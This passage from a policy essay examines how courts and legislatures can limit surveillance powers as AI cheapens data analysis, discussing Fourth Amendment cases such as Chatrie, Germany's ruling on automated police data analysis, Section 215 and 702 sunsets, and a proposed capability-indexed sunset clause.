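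The IRS also learns things that have nothing to do with the debt. The bitcoin ledger can reveal whom a person paid, including a political group or a clinic. An address on a return can lead ICE to a worker who has paid all their taxes. The duty to pay tax doesn't determine what else officials may do with the information, so rules on reusing it can limit the growth of official power without protecting evaders.

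The argument about penalties is weaker than it first appears. American law generally adds a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax for carelessness and 75% for fraud. Suppose a cheat who is caught pays the tax plus the fraud penalty, or 1.75 times the tax due. Cheating then saves money on average if the chance of being caught is below 1 ÷ 1.75, or about 57%. The IRS catches a far smaller share of cheats than that where nobody else reports the income to it, so better detection would make the fraud penalty a more effective deterrent without making it excessive.

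Flat penalties are more troubling. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report them every year, and an innocent failure to report can cost $10,000, even if they owe no tax. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the government demanded $2.72 million from a man who filed five years of reports late, counting 272 accounts separately. The Supreme Court held that the penalty applied per report, which reduced the total to $50,000. If software found every missing report, the government could impose such penalties on many people who had not known the rule. Congress could reduce the penalty where no tax was due, or let people correct a first mistake without a penalty, and still give the IRS the tools to find those who hide income.

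## What courts will and will not correct

When a power has grown, judges can limit it by changing how they read the constitution or the statute behind it. American judges have done this repeatedly under the Fourth Amendment, though usually years after police began using the tool they were ruling on.

### Equilibrium adjustment

Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argued that many rules of American search law that seem haphazard make sense as responses to change. When a new tool makes evidence much easier for the government to get, the Supreme Court tends to tighten the rule until police have roughly the power they had before. When change makes evidence harder to get, the Court loosens the rule. For example, police need a warrant to search a house, but the Court let them search a car for the same evidence without one because cars gave criminals a new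 way to hide it.

Kerr starts with an imaginary "Year Zero", when neither criminals nor police had any tools. Officers could only watch suspects in public, question witnesses, search by hand and make arrests. Every invention since then has shifted the balance toward police or criminals, and today's rules are the accumulated corrections. He does not claim that this explains every rule; those on whether a court may use illegally obtained evidence, for instance, have changed for other reasons.

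Six Supreme Court cases show how the correction works and how long it takes.

| Case | What police used | When they used it | When the Court ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* | A beeper hidden in a chloroform container | 1980 | 1983 |
| *Kyllo* | A heat sensor pointed at a house | 1992 | 2001 |
| *Jones* | A GPS tracker on a car for 28 days | 2005 | 2012 |
| *Riley* | A search of an arrested man's phone | 2009 | 2014 |
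| *Carpenter* | At least seven days of phone location records | 2011 | 2018 |
| *Chatrie* | Two hours of Google location records | 2019 | 2026 |

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to follow a drum of chloroform from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because a police car could have followed the same route on public roads. It added that "different constitutional principles" might apply if police ever gained the means to watch everyone around the clock. A year later, it held that police needed a warrant to monitor a beeper inside a house.

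*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) fits the theory better. Agents on the street used a thermal imager and found that a garage wall and roof were unusually hot, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. Without the device, they would have had to go inside to learn this. The Court called the scan a search, to preserve the privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. But it limited the rule to technology that is "not in general public use". Kerr pointed out that by 2011, heat-sensing thermometers sold for about $50. A protection worded this way can disappear as the tool gets cheaper and more people use it.

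All nine justices found a search in *Jones*, but the majority relied on agents having physically attached the tracker to the car. That reasoning would not cover tracking through a phone. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court refused to extend to phones an old rule that lets police search whatever an arrested person is carrying, because a phone holds far more information than a handbag. *Carpenter* then covered location records held by phone companies, which let police reconstruct the past movements of people nobody had suspected at the time.

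The last four cases are the fairest test of the theory, because Kerr published it before the Court decided them. The Court tightened the rule in each one, as he would have expected.

### Which past to restore

Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that Kerr's theory does not tell judges which balance to restore. Colonial Americans heated their houses with fires, and anyone on the road could see the smoke. A judge restoring the colonial balance in *Kyllo* should therefore have let the agents use the thermal imager. Slobogin also thought some important rulings were the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the 1970s, the Court left bank records and dialled telephone numbers unprotected, which gave police far more information than early investigators could have collected.

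His broader complaint was that Kerr's approach is a disguised form of originalism, the view that the constitution keeps the meaning it had when adopted. People who know about modern police states may reasonably want more protection from mass data analysis than colonists would have thought to ask for, and a theory that only restores an old balance cannot provide it.

Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012) that the baseline is the period before the relevant change in technology, which need not be the eighteenth century. In *Jones*, the majority looked back to 1791 and Justice Alito only to the "pre-computer age", but both found a search. Kerr conceded that judges can choose different baselines and reach different results. He thought a theory of Fourth Amendment law could frame such debates but not settle them.

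That is a reasonable scholarly answer, but it is little help to an overseer, who cannot predict from the theory whether a court will restrict a particular tool.

### How a geofence warrant works

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage and witnesses suggested that he had been talking on a mobile phone as he approached, but police could not identify him. They used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were inside a chosen area at a chosen time.

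Google could answer such warrants because its Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had turned it on. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement, which the Virginia police followed.

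| Step | What Google gave the police | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere during two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

A magistrate approved all three steps at the start, but the officers chose whom to pursue at steps two and three. They asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The step-two data showed some users' trips to homes, a school and a hospital. One of the three people they identified was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left immediately after it.

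Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under an exception for officers who rely on a warrant in good faith. On appeal, fourteen judges split evenly over whether there had been a search.

### What the Court decided in *Chatrie*

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

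The government mainly argued that two hours of location records reveal too little to be protected. Kagan answered that even one trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. She also rejected the idea that protection begins only once police have collected a certain amount. In *Katz*, agents had recorded just 18 minutes of calls. A threshold would also be hard to apply. If police could take six hours of records without a warrant, they might ask for six hours in the morning and six more in the afternoon.

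Kagan also reasoned that police could choose any two hours from a complete record of people's movements, so a short request was "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit". Under this reasoning, the size of the whole database matters, as well as the small part that officials choose to look at. This idea is promising for anyone worried about AI, because AI makes it easier to find the few useful items in a huge collection.

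The government fell back on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements with Google. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. In her view, people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a smartphone. She compared location records to emails, photographs and calendars, but the holding covers only location.

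Gorsuch would have asked whether the records were Chatrie's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete them, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. Gorsuch also asked why two hours of digital tracking should count as a search when an officer could follow a man for two hours without a warrant.

The answer depends on the comparison. At Bankston and Soltani's rates, five agents in five cars could follow one man for two hours for $550, which police could always have afforded. But the officers applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery, and no amount of money would have let them go back to that afternoon and follow 19 strangers.

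### The dissent and the questions sent back

Alito, whose *Jones* opinion Kagan quoted several times, wrote the main dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas joined one part of it and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined others. Alito argued that Chatrie had volunteered his data, since about two-thirds of Google account holders did not use Location History. He also noted that the request was brief and centred on a public place. Barrett wrote separately that she accepted *Carpenter* but thought it did not protect public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

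Alito's best point was to ask whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, a question the majority did not answer. Card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist as clearly as a phone's movements can, yet an agency that wants to run a model over payment data can still rely on the third-party doctrine.

The Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. It told the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, to consider whether police had probable cause at each step and whether the warrant described the search specifically enough. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held steps two and three unlawful, because the warrant gave officers no criteria for choosing whom to pursue. The Fourth Circuit may also reconsider the good-faith exception. Alito called Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence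 excluded "virtually zero".

Google, the main source of geofence data, had already moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025, eleven months before the ruling. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The ruling still matters for other companies that hold location records.

### Whether courts should wait

Kerr thinks the Court should usually wait until a technology settles down. In 1928, while the telephone's role was still changing, it held that wiretapping was not a search, and it did not correct the mistake until 1967. He also argues that legislatures can write more flexible rules, and are more likely to do so if judges have not ruled first. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed in a 2010 case about text messages on a police officer's work pager, calling changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

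The case for waiting is weaker for AI. Its price and abilities can change substantially within a year, so a court that waits for them to stabilize may never rule. Congress also has not reliably acted when courts stayed silent, as the failed 2024 bill on data purchases shows.

The good-faith exception can make the wait longer. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Court extended it to officers who had relied on an earlier court ruling. Kerr warned that a defendant who persuades judges to overturn such a ruling may still be convicted on the same evidence. Few defendants will pay lawyers to challenge a ruling if winning would help only other people.

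### What these rulings leave alone

*Chatrie* does not settle whether police can buy records they would need a warrant to demand. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", which favors agencies that buy it instead. But she also wrote that they intrude when they "access" Location History, which could include buying it.

In these rulings, the courts also said little about what officials may do with data after obtaining it lawfully. *Riley* comes closest to addressing this, since police had lawfully taken the phone but still needed a warrant to look inside. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly about stored messages in *Hasbajrami*. But neither court considered software that draws new conclusions from records the government already holds. In *Chatrie*, the justices did not discuss what police could later do with the movements of the other 18 users.

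Filming a public place for months is another gap. Police sometimes fix cameras to utility poles outside a suspect's home. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a federal appeals court held that about 18 months of pole-camera filming was not a search, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Another appeals court split evenly in 2022 over eight months of filming. As of *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court had not ruled on pole cameras.

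Eighteen months of continuous filming produces about 13,000 hours of video per camera, which would take an officer more than six years of work to watch. Software can search it for every visitor in far less time. A defendant could cite *Chatrie* to argue that this gives police the same power to look back in time. The government would reply that the camera records only what a passer-by could see, whereas people carry their phones into homes and clinics. That difference makes the outcome hard to predict.

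Secret programmes are the largest gap in what courts correct. All six cases in the table began with a criminal prosecution, which gave the defendant a reason to find out how police had got their evidence and a chance to object. If an agency uses a model to build a watchlist or choose whom to question, there may never be a trial. People who only suspect they are under surveillance have trouble suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. The plaintiffs in *ACLU v. Clapper* were able to sue only because of the Snowden leak.

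### Reading old statutes narrowly

A court can sometimes avoid the constitutional question by deciding that the statute never granted the power. Under a clear-statement rule, judges find certain powers in a law only if the legislature granted them in plain words. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the Supreme Court ordered the government to release Mitsuye Endo, a loyal Japanese American citizen, from a wartime camp. The government relied on broad wartime powers that did not mention detaining loyal citizens. The Court assumed lawmakers meant to restrict citizens only as far as their words "clearly and unmistakably" showed.

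The major-questions doctrine is a newer rule of this kind. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an environmental agency needed clear authority from Congress to push electricity generation away from coal. The agency had relied on a little-used section of a decades-old law. A judge could likewise ask whether Congress, in an old surveillance statute, meant a power to keep messages to include a power to profile everyone who wrote them. The Second Circuit did something close to this in *ACLU v. Clapper*.

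This approach has a practical advantage over a constitutional ruling because Congress can reverse it by passing a clearer law. That should appeal to judges such as Alito who think legislatures should take the lead on new technology.

But it works best when an agency claims a new power openly. The environmental agency had published a rule that opponents could attack. An agency that connects a better model to its database may announce nothing and see no need to reinterpret the law. Even if the change becomes public, the statute may contain no vague word for a court to read narrowly. If it lets officials "search" stored records, a search with a language model is probably still a search. Gorsuch explained in *Chatrie* that an eighteenth-century right covers electronic records because legal terms "can bear more applications" than their drafters expected, and the same principle lets an old power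 cover new tools.

Judges would also have to decide when a gradual improvement becomes a major question. A tenfold fall in cost might be a sensible sign, but no American court has adopted such a test. Clear-statement rules are therefore more useful against a bold new interpretation, like the one that allowed bulk telephone collection, than against an agency that keeps doing the same thing more cheaply.

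### Germany: analysis as a separate intrusion

German judges have directly considered how police analyse data they already hold. In 2018 the state of Hesse gave its police a legal basis for software that combines and analyses data from different police databases. The system, HessenData, uses technology from the American company Palantir. Hamburg passed a similar provision in December 2019. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, organised constitutional complaints against both provisions.

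On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court held in *Automated data analysis* that such analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data the software processes. This right gives people some control over the use of their personal data. Even if police collected each record lawfully, they need a separate justification for the analysis. Under this approach, an agency could not avoid justifying the analysis by saying that no person had read the results.

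The seriousness of the interference depends partly on how police got the data. Secretly recorded conversations need more protection than a routine crime report, and police who reuse data for a new purpose must justify the change. The amount of data and the method of analysis also matter. A search for matching names is less serious than software that predicts who might commit a crime. The judges saw particular risks in self-learning systems, because officials may be unable to trace how the system reached its conclusion.

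A statute that permits serious interference must meet strict conditions. Police may use the analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when the facts point to an "identifiable danger" (DW, *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'*, 2023). The court found the Hesse and Hamburg provisions unconstitutional. Both let police act before there is an identifiable danger, to prevent certain serious crimes, and put almost no limits on the data or methods.

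Hamburg's police had not yet used the technology, according to VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police*. The German court therefore looked at what the statute allowed, as the Dutch court had in the SyRI case. The judges could consider future tools before anyone had been arrested, whereas Chatrie had to wait seven years for a ruling on a tool that Google had already withdrawn. In England, *Bridges* also depended on whether the rules left police too much freedom, but the force was already using the cameras.

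Under the German approach, police may lose a useful tool, or wait years for it, because of harms that have not happened. Judges may also predict future uses wrongly, which is one of Kerr's reasons for delay. The court reduced these problems by letting legislatures either allow powerful analysis under strict conditions or set looser conditions if they limit the data and methods.

Several states have since chosen to legislate. The court declared Hamburg's provision void but gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to amend its own, and Hesse did so that summer. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for his state's analysis system, VeRA, as euro security (2023) reported. The Bavarian parliament passed the law in July 2024, and campaigners challenged it before the Constitutional Court a year later. In Baden-Württemberg, the police signed a contract for Palantir's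 software in March 2025, but the state parliament did not authorise its use until November. By then, refusing would have meant paying for software the police could not use.

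## Sunset clauses, by date and by capability

A legislature can also limit a power when creating it by including a sunset clause, which ends the authority on a set date unless lawmakers vote to renew it. English parliaments were using sunset clauses by 1500, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, which he took to be the length of a generation.

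Ordinary laws continue until the legislature repeals them. In the United States, repealing a power is hard when the president wants to keep it, because he can veto the bill. To override him, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A power with an end date expires if a majority in either chamber declines to renew it. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that an end date also makes the executive branch explain why it still needs the power.

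A sunset clause requires legislators to vote on whether to renew a power, even if no one has noticed that it has expanded. This makes the clause seem well suited to silent expansion, but legislators can vote without finding out how the power has changed.

### Section 215: seven renewals and a leak

Only 16 of the Patriot Act's more than 150 provisions had an end date, 31 December 2005. CDT's *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004) points out that some of the 16 were uncontroversial, while some of the most disputed provisions had no end date. After more than twenty hearings and two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006. It kept end dates for Section 215 and for roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Waxman and Masters report in *Extending Patriot Act Powers* that one later extension lasted only ninety days, to allow more debate.

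Congress had renewed Section 215 seven times by mid-2015, according to Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine*. Several of those votes prolonged the NSA's bulk collection of call records before the public knew about it. The next deadline fell in June 2015, two years after the Snowden leak, and this time Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection.

Just Security concludes that the reform needed both the sunset and the leak. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* gives the sunset more of the credit, arguing that without a deadline Congress might have left the programme intact. The earlier renewals support Just Security's view, because the deadline had changed little before the leak showed people what they were renewing. The reform was also narrow. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observed that it did not change Section 702 or Executive Order 12333.

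Section 215 finally expired on 15 March 2020. The House had just passed a renewal, and the Senate passed a different version in May, but the two chambers never agreed on a final bill. *Congress Gets to Check the President* notes that a bipartisan majority of senators had wanted to stop the government from using Section 215 to obtain people's web browsing records.

The law went back to its narrower 1998 wording, which requires specific facts about a particular person, but investigations already open could still use the broader version. This episode is useful to drafters because Congress had an older, narrower text to fall back on, which restored a practical limit while leaving the FBI some authority.

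### Section 702: renewal, then a lapse

Congress gave Section 702 an end date from the start and renewed it three times before letting it expire.

| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Enacted Section 702, with an end date in 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it to the end of 2017 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it to the end of 2023 |
| December 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 in the annual defence bill |
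| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years |
| Spring 2026 | Postponed the end date for short periods |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it expire |

The 2024 renewal shows that legislators can use a deadline to expand a power as well as restrain it. The renewal made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, describes them as protections for Americans that also improved the FBI's poor record of compliance. But Goitein (2026) told Congress that the same Act let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. French legislators likewise expanded the tax office's social media experiment when its three-year term ended.

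Two days before the 2026 deadline, Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, complained that Congress had put off the decision on Section 702 for months. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. This immediate obstacle had little to do with how the programme had changed. A House vote then failed, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, noted that Section 702 was about to expire for the first time.

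Collection continued after Section 702 expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force last until their own expiry dates, and that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reportedly gave a one-year approval in March 2026. The Brennan Center calculates that this approval runs until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the law expired. Until then, companies must still comply with the government's demands. The FISC reached the same conclusion in 2008 about a temporary forerunner of Section 702 that expired that year.

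After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target. If it sought one for each of the roughly 350,000 people it targeted in 2025, the FISC's eleven judges would have to decide about 32,000 applications each. AI could draft the applications but could not lawfully replace the judges, so the lapse would restore a practical limit that better software can't easily remove.

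It is unclear whether that will happen. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach it to this year's defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Himes, who supports renewal, warned that if Congress waits until next year, "it's going to be a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill, because members would get no proper debate on the programme. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not settled the matter as of 18 November.

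### What the lapse adds to the evidence

The lapse of Section 702 shows that Congress can let even a prized power expire. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). However, the lapse does not show that a sunset makes legislators examine how a power has grown. Campaigners raised the subject, and EPIC (2026) warned Congress that the government wanted to use AI on Section 702 data, but an argument about an appointment decided the timing of the lapse.

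The agencies did not lose their sources all at once, which weakens the claim that a sunset must cause a sudden and dangerous gap. But during those nine months, the lapse itself does not stop an agency from connecting a better model to the data if its approved procedures allow it.

When a statute expires, the executive may replace it with something harder to oversee. Six days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to find other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Like Executive Order 12333, such an order might have no end date and need no court approval. A sunset clause can guard against this by barring officials from using any other authority for the same surveillance once the original authority ends. A president might still claim a constitutional power to continue, but would then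 be acting against an explicit law.

### What studies of sunset clauses found

Most of the research concerns counterterrorism laws, which legislatures often pass in a hurry. *Do sunset clauses work?* (Blackbourn, 2016) found that sunset clauses in British and Australian anti-terrorism laws had rarely ended the measures. Blackbourn argues that legislators included the clauses mainly to guarantee a later review.

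Some of those later reviews were brief. Four members, including the minister who wanted the renewal, spoke in the 2003 House of Lords debate on whether Britain should keep detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. In 2016 a committee spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of powers to restrict suspects' movements and contacts. One member complained that nobody had told the committee how those powers had worked. The full House of Commons then approved the renewal without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

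Two cases went better. In 2003, Australia gave its security service new questioning and detention powers for three years (Vermeulen, Deering and McCarthy, 2016, *Report on Legal Understandings of Impact, Legitimacy and Effectiveness in Counter-Terrorism*). Before the powers expired, a parliamentary committee held four public hearings, received 113 submissions and made 19 recommendations. The government accepted six in full and six in part, which gave people facing questioning more safeguards. It also renewed the powers for ten years, although the committee had recommended five and a half.

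Canada's Parliament let powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning expire in 2007, after the government failed to show convincingly that it needed them. It restored them about six years later with another five-year limit. The Canadian and Australian cases suggest that a deadline works best when somebody has to produce evidence before the vote. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) similarly concludes that sunsets protect people only if they are well drafted and come with a substantive review.

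Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that sunsets make matters worse. Legislators who dislike a bill accept it because it seems temporary. But when the expiry date arrives, conditions are not as calm as they had expected and the president still dominates the debate, so the law becomes permanent in practice. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013) report in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* that critics call the clause a "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad laws pass.

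Lauenroth answers that broad laws and sunsets often appear together without one causing the other. No study can test whether Congress would have passed a narrower Patriot Act in 2001 without sunset clauses. Berman's point about expectations is harder to dismiss, and AI makes it stronger. A legislator who agrees to a five-year power may expect to vote on much the same power five years later. By then, the cost of using it will have fallen about sixfold if it halves every two years, or about a thousandfold if it halves every six months, but the sunset date is the same in both cases.

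### Building a sunset around capability

A capability-indexed sunset ends an authority when a stated measure of capability crosses a threshold. American law already ties some programmes to measurements. Extended unemployment benefits, for example, start and stop in each state as its unemployment rate crosses levels set by law. The hypothetical clause below applies the idea to an agency that may keep and search messages.

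> **Section 9. Expiry.** (a) The authority in section 4 ends nine months after the Inspector certifies that the review cost is one-tenth of the baseline or less. (b) The review cost is the cost of examining the test messages to the standard in the Schedule, using the agency's tools or any on public sale, whichever are cheaper. It includes the cost of the checks that the agency requires officials to make. (c) The baseline is the review cost on the day this Act takes effect. (d) The Inspector shall publish the review cost, as a share of the baseline, every three months. (e) If the Inspector publishes no figure for six months, the authority ends three months later. (f) The authority ends in any case five years after this Act takes effect.

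The **measure** is the price of screening a fixed set of test messages to a given standard of accuracy. The messages would be fictional, with a known number of threats planted among ordinary conversations. The standard is needed because a cheap model that missed every threat would otherwise count as progress. It might require the agency to find 95% of the threats and wrongly flag no more than one innocent message in a thousand.

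A drafter could add a second test for abilities that cost doesn't capture, such as naming an anonymous writer. Its threshold would have to be a level, such as 80% of writers identified, rather than a multiple, because a model that identifies 42% today can never identify ten times as many.

The baseline can matter more than the threshold. In the earlier example, reading a million people's messages cost $60 million with staff and $3.75 million with a cheap model and human checks. If Congress added this clause to an old statute today with a baseline of $3.75 million, the clause would not count the sixteenfold fall in cost that had already happened. To count it, Congress would have to set the baseline at $60 million.

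The same figures show why the clause counts checks by officials. The model accounts for only about $3,300 of the $3.75 million, so making it free would cut the total by less than 0.1%, and price cuts alone would never trigger the sunset. But if the agency stopped requiring checks, and the model met the standard without them, the cost would fall more than a thousandfold and trigger the sunset at once. That is sensible, because the officials' time was the remaining practical limit.

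### How soon it would act

The threshold here is a tenfold fall in cost, which Bankston and Soltani proposed as a sign that a new technique has changed surveillance. If the cost halves every *h* months, it falls to 2^(−*t*/*h*) of the baseline after *t* months and reaches one-tenth when *t* = *h* × log₂10, or about 3.32 × *h*. The table shows how many months the cost takes to cross each of three possible thresholds.

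| Cost halves every | Fivefold fall | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 months | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| 12 months | 28 | 40 | 80 |
| 24 months | 56 | 80 | 159 |

With a tenfold threshold, the five-year backstop comes before the crossing only if the cost takes longer than about 18 months to halve, which is true only in the last row. The backstop is still worth having when the cost falls faster, because the measure could fail or miss the kind of growth that turns out to matter.

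The three-month row is realistic for model prices alone. OpenAI estimates that the cost of a task fell from a dollar to about six cents in a year, halving roughly every three months. A law that measured only that price would come up for renewal in less than a year. Counting officials' checks as well would slow the measure down. A drafter could also choose a hundredfold threshold, which would mean fewer votes but let the power grow further before each one.

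The clause could also require the Inspector to alert the legislature at one-fifth of the baseline. The fall from there to one-tenth takes one halving period, so lawmakers would get about six months' notice in the second row and a year's in the third, plus the nine months after certification.

The authority need not end entirely when the AI crosses the capability threshold. Following the example of Section 215, the legislature could write the narrower text in advance. Officials might keep the power to search for named suspects and read the results themselves, but lose the power to have software read everyone's messages. They would need a new vote to regain the wider power.

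### Where the design could fail

An agency may have secret tools that are far better than anything on sale. Clause (b) partly addresses this by counting public tools as well as the agency's own, since an agency can nearly always buy what everyone else can. The public price therefore sets a maximum for the review cost, and outsiders can check it by running the same test. An inspector with a security clearance would test the secret tools and publish only the final ratio. Even so, a foreign government could learn something if the ratio fell sharply while public prices did not change, so the agency would have a fair argument for publishing it less often.

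An agency that measured itself would have an incentive to look slow. It could test an old system, or formally require elaborate checks that staff skip in practice. An independent inspector is better placed to notice this, but a president can remove inspectors, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once. Under clause (e), the agency loses the authority if nobody publishes a figure, so it has a reason to want the post filled. The clause does not protect against a compliant inspector who publishes a false figure.

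Technical thresholds in AI law can become outdated as training becomes more efficient. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a model below either threshold can come to match an older one above it. A ratio based on a task stays useful longer, because it doesn't depend on how the model got its ability. The task can still become outdated, for instance if the agency moves from text to video.

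The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. Giving an agency or its ministry the same control over the agency's sunset would be unwise. The Inspector could update the test messages but leave any change to the tenfold ratio to the legislature. Running both the old and new tests for one period would keep the figures comparable, much as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

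The risk of renewal by habit is greater with a capability trigger than with a fixed date, because the votes could come more often. Each renewal would also reset the baseline, so three routine votes could approve a thousandfold growth in tenfold steps. The Inspector's report should therefore give the change since the original Act as well as since the last vote. It should also include the number of people the power now reaches and its error rate, information that British committees lacked.

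Berman's objection also applies to technical triggers, which may reassure legislators even more than a date does and persuade them to accept a power they would otherwise have refused. They should ask whether they would accept the power as it would be just below the threshold, since the clause lets the power grow that far without another vote.

A capability sunset could also take effect at a bad time. A fixed date lets everyone plan, but a competitor's price cut could trigger a capability sunset during a war. The warning and the nine months of notice reduce this risk, and the legislature can renew the authority early if it wants to keep it. Lawmakers could also allow an extension of ninety days in a declared emergency, but only one, because with unlimited extensions the executive could keep the authority indefinitely.

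### What the US Constitution allows

Congress may make a law depend on a fact that somebody else establishes. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court considered a tariff law that let sugar, coffee and some other goods into the country free of duty. If the president found that an exporting country was imposing unfair duties on American goods, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and duties fixed by Congress would apply. The Court held that this did not give him the power to make law, because Congress had decided what would happen and he only determined whether the condition had been met.

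The Supreme Court still gives Congress wide room to rely on others' judgement. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold the charges that fund telephone and internet service in rural and poor areas. The challengers objected that Congress had set no numerical limit on the amount. The Court held that an "intelligible principle" was enough, meaning a general policy and boundaries that the agency must follow. A sunset clause triggered by a tenfold fall in the cost of a defined task would set a much more precise standard.

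The clause should still leave the certifier no choice about the consequences. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending after signing them into law. It distinguished *Field* partly because the president in that case had to act once he had found the fact. The wording "the authority ends" is therefore safer than "the President may end the authority".

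Congress can't decide for itself that an agency's capability has crossed the threshold without passing a new law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to remain in the country after he overstayed his student visa. A statute let either chamber overturn such decisions by a simple vote, and the House overturned this one. The Supreme Court struck down that provision because an act that changes people's legal rights must pass both chambers and go to the president. A clause that let the House, or a committee, declare the threshold crossed would fail for the same reason.

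A sunset clause gives each chamber back much of the power it lost in *Chadha*. Both chambers and the president agree to the expiry when they enact the original law, so the authority ends without another vote, and either chamber can block a renewal by doing nothing.

GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, has the right skills to be the certifier and some distance from the agencies, but giving it that role raises a constitutional difficulty. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let the head of GAO determine automatic budget cuts, because Congress can remove him and so would control how the law was carried out. GAO could safely run the tests and publish the results, but an official in the executive branch should make the formal finding. For a power like Section 702, the FISC could probably make the finding instead, when the government applies for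 yearly approval.

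## Requiring new approval when the tool changes

A re-authorisation trigger stops officials from using a new tool, or an old tool in a new way, until somebody approves it. The underlying authority stays in force, whereas a sunset clause ends the whole power unless it is renewed. For example, an agency with authority to search stored messages could go on searching them by name while it waits for approval to use a language model. Because officials keep what they already have, a slow approval does less damage than a missed renewal.

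### Choices in drafting a trigger

The drafter has to decide which events require fresh approval.

| Event | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A language model that replaces a keyword index | Better results from the same model, after staff write better instructions or connect it to other software |
| New data source | Purchased location records joined to camera footage | Deeper analysis of data the agency already holds |
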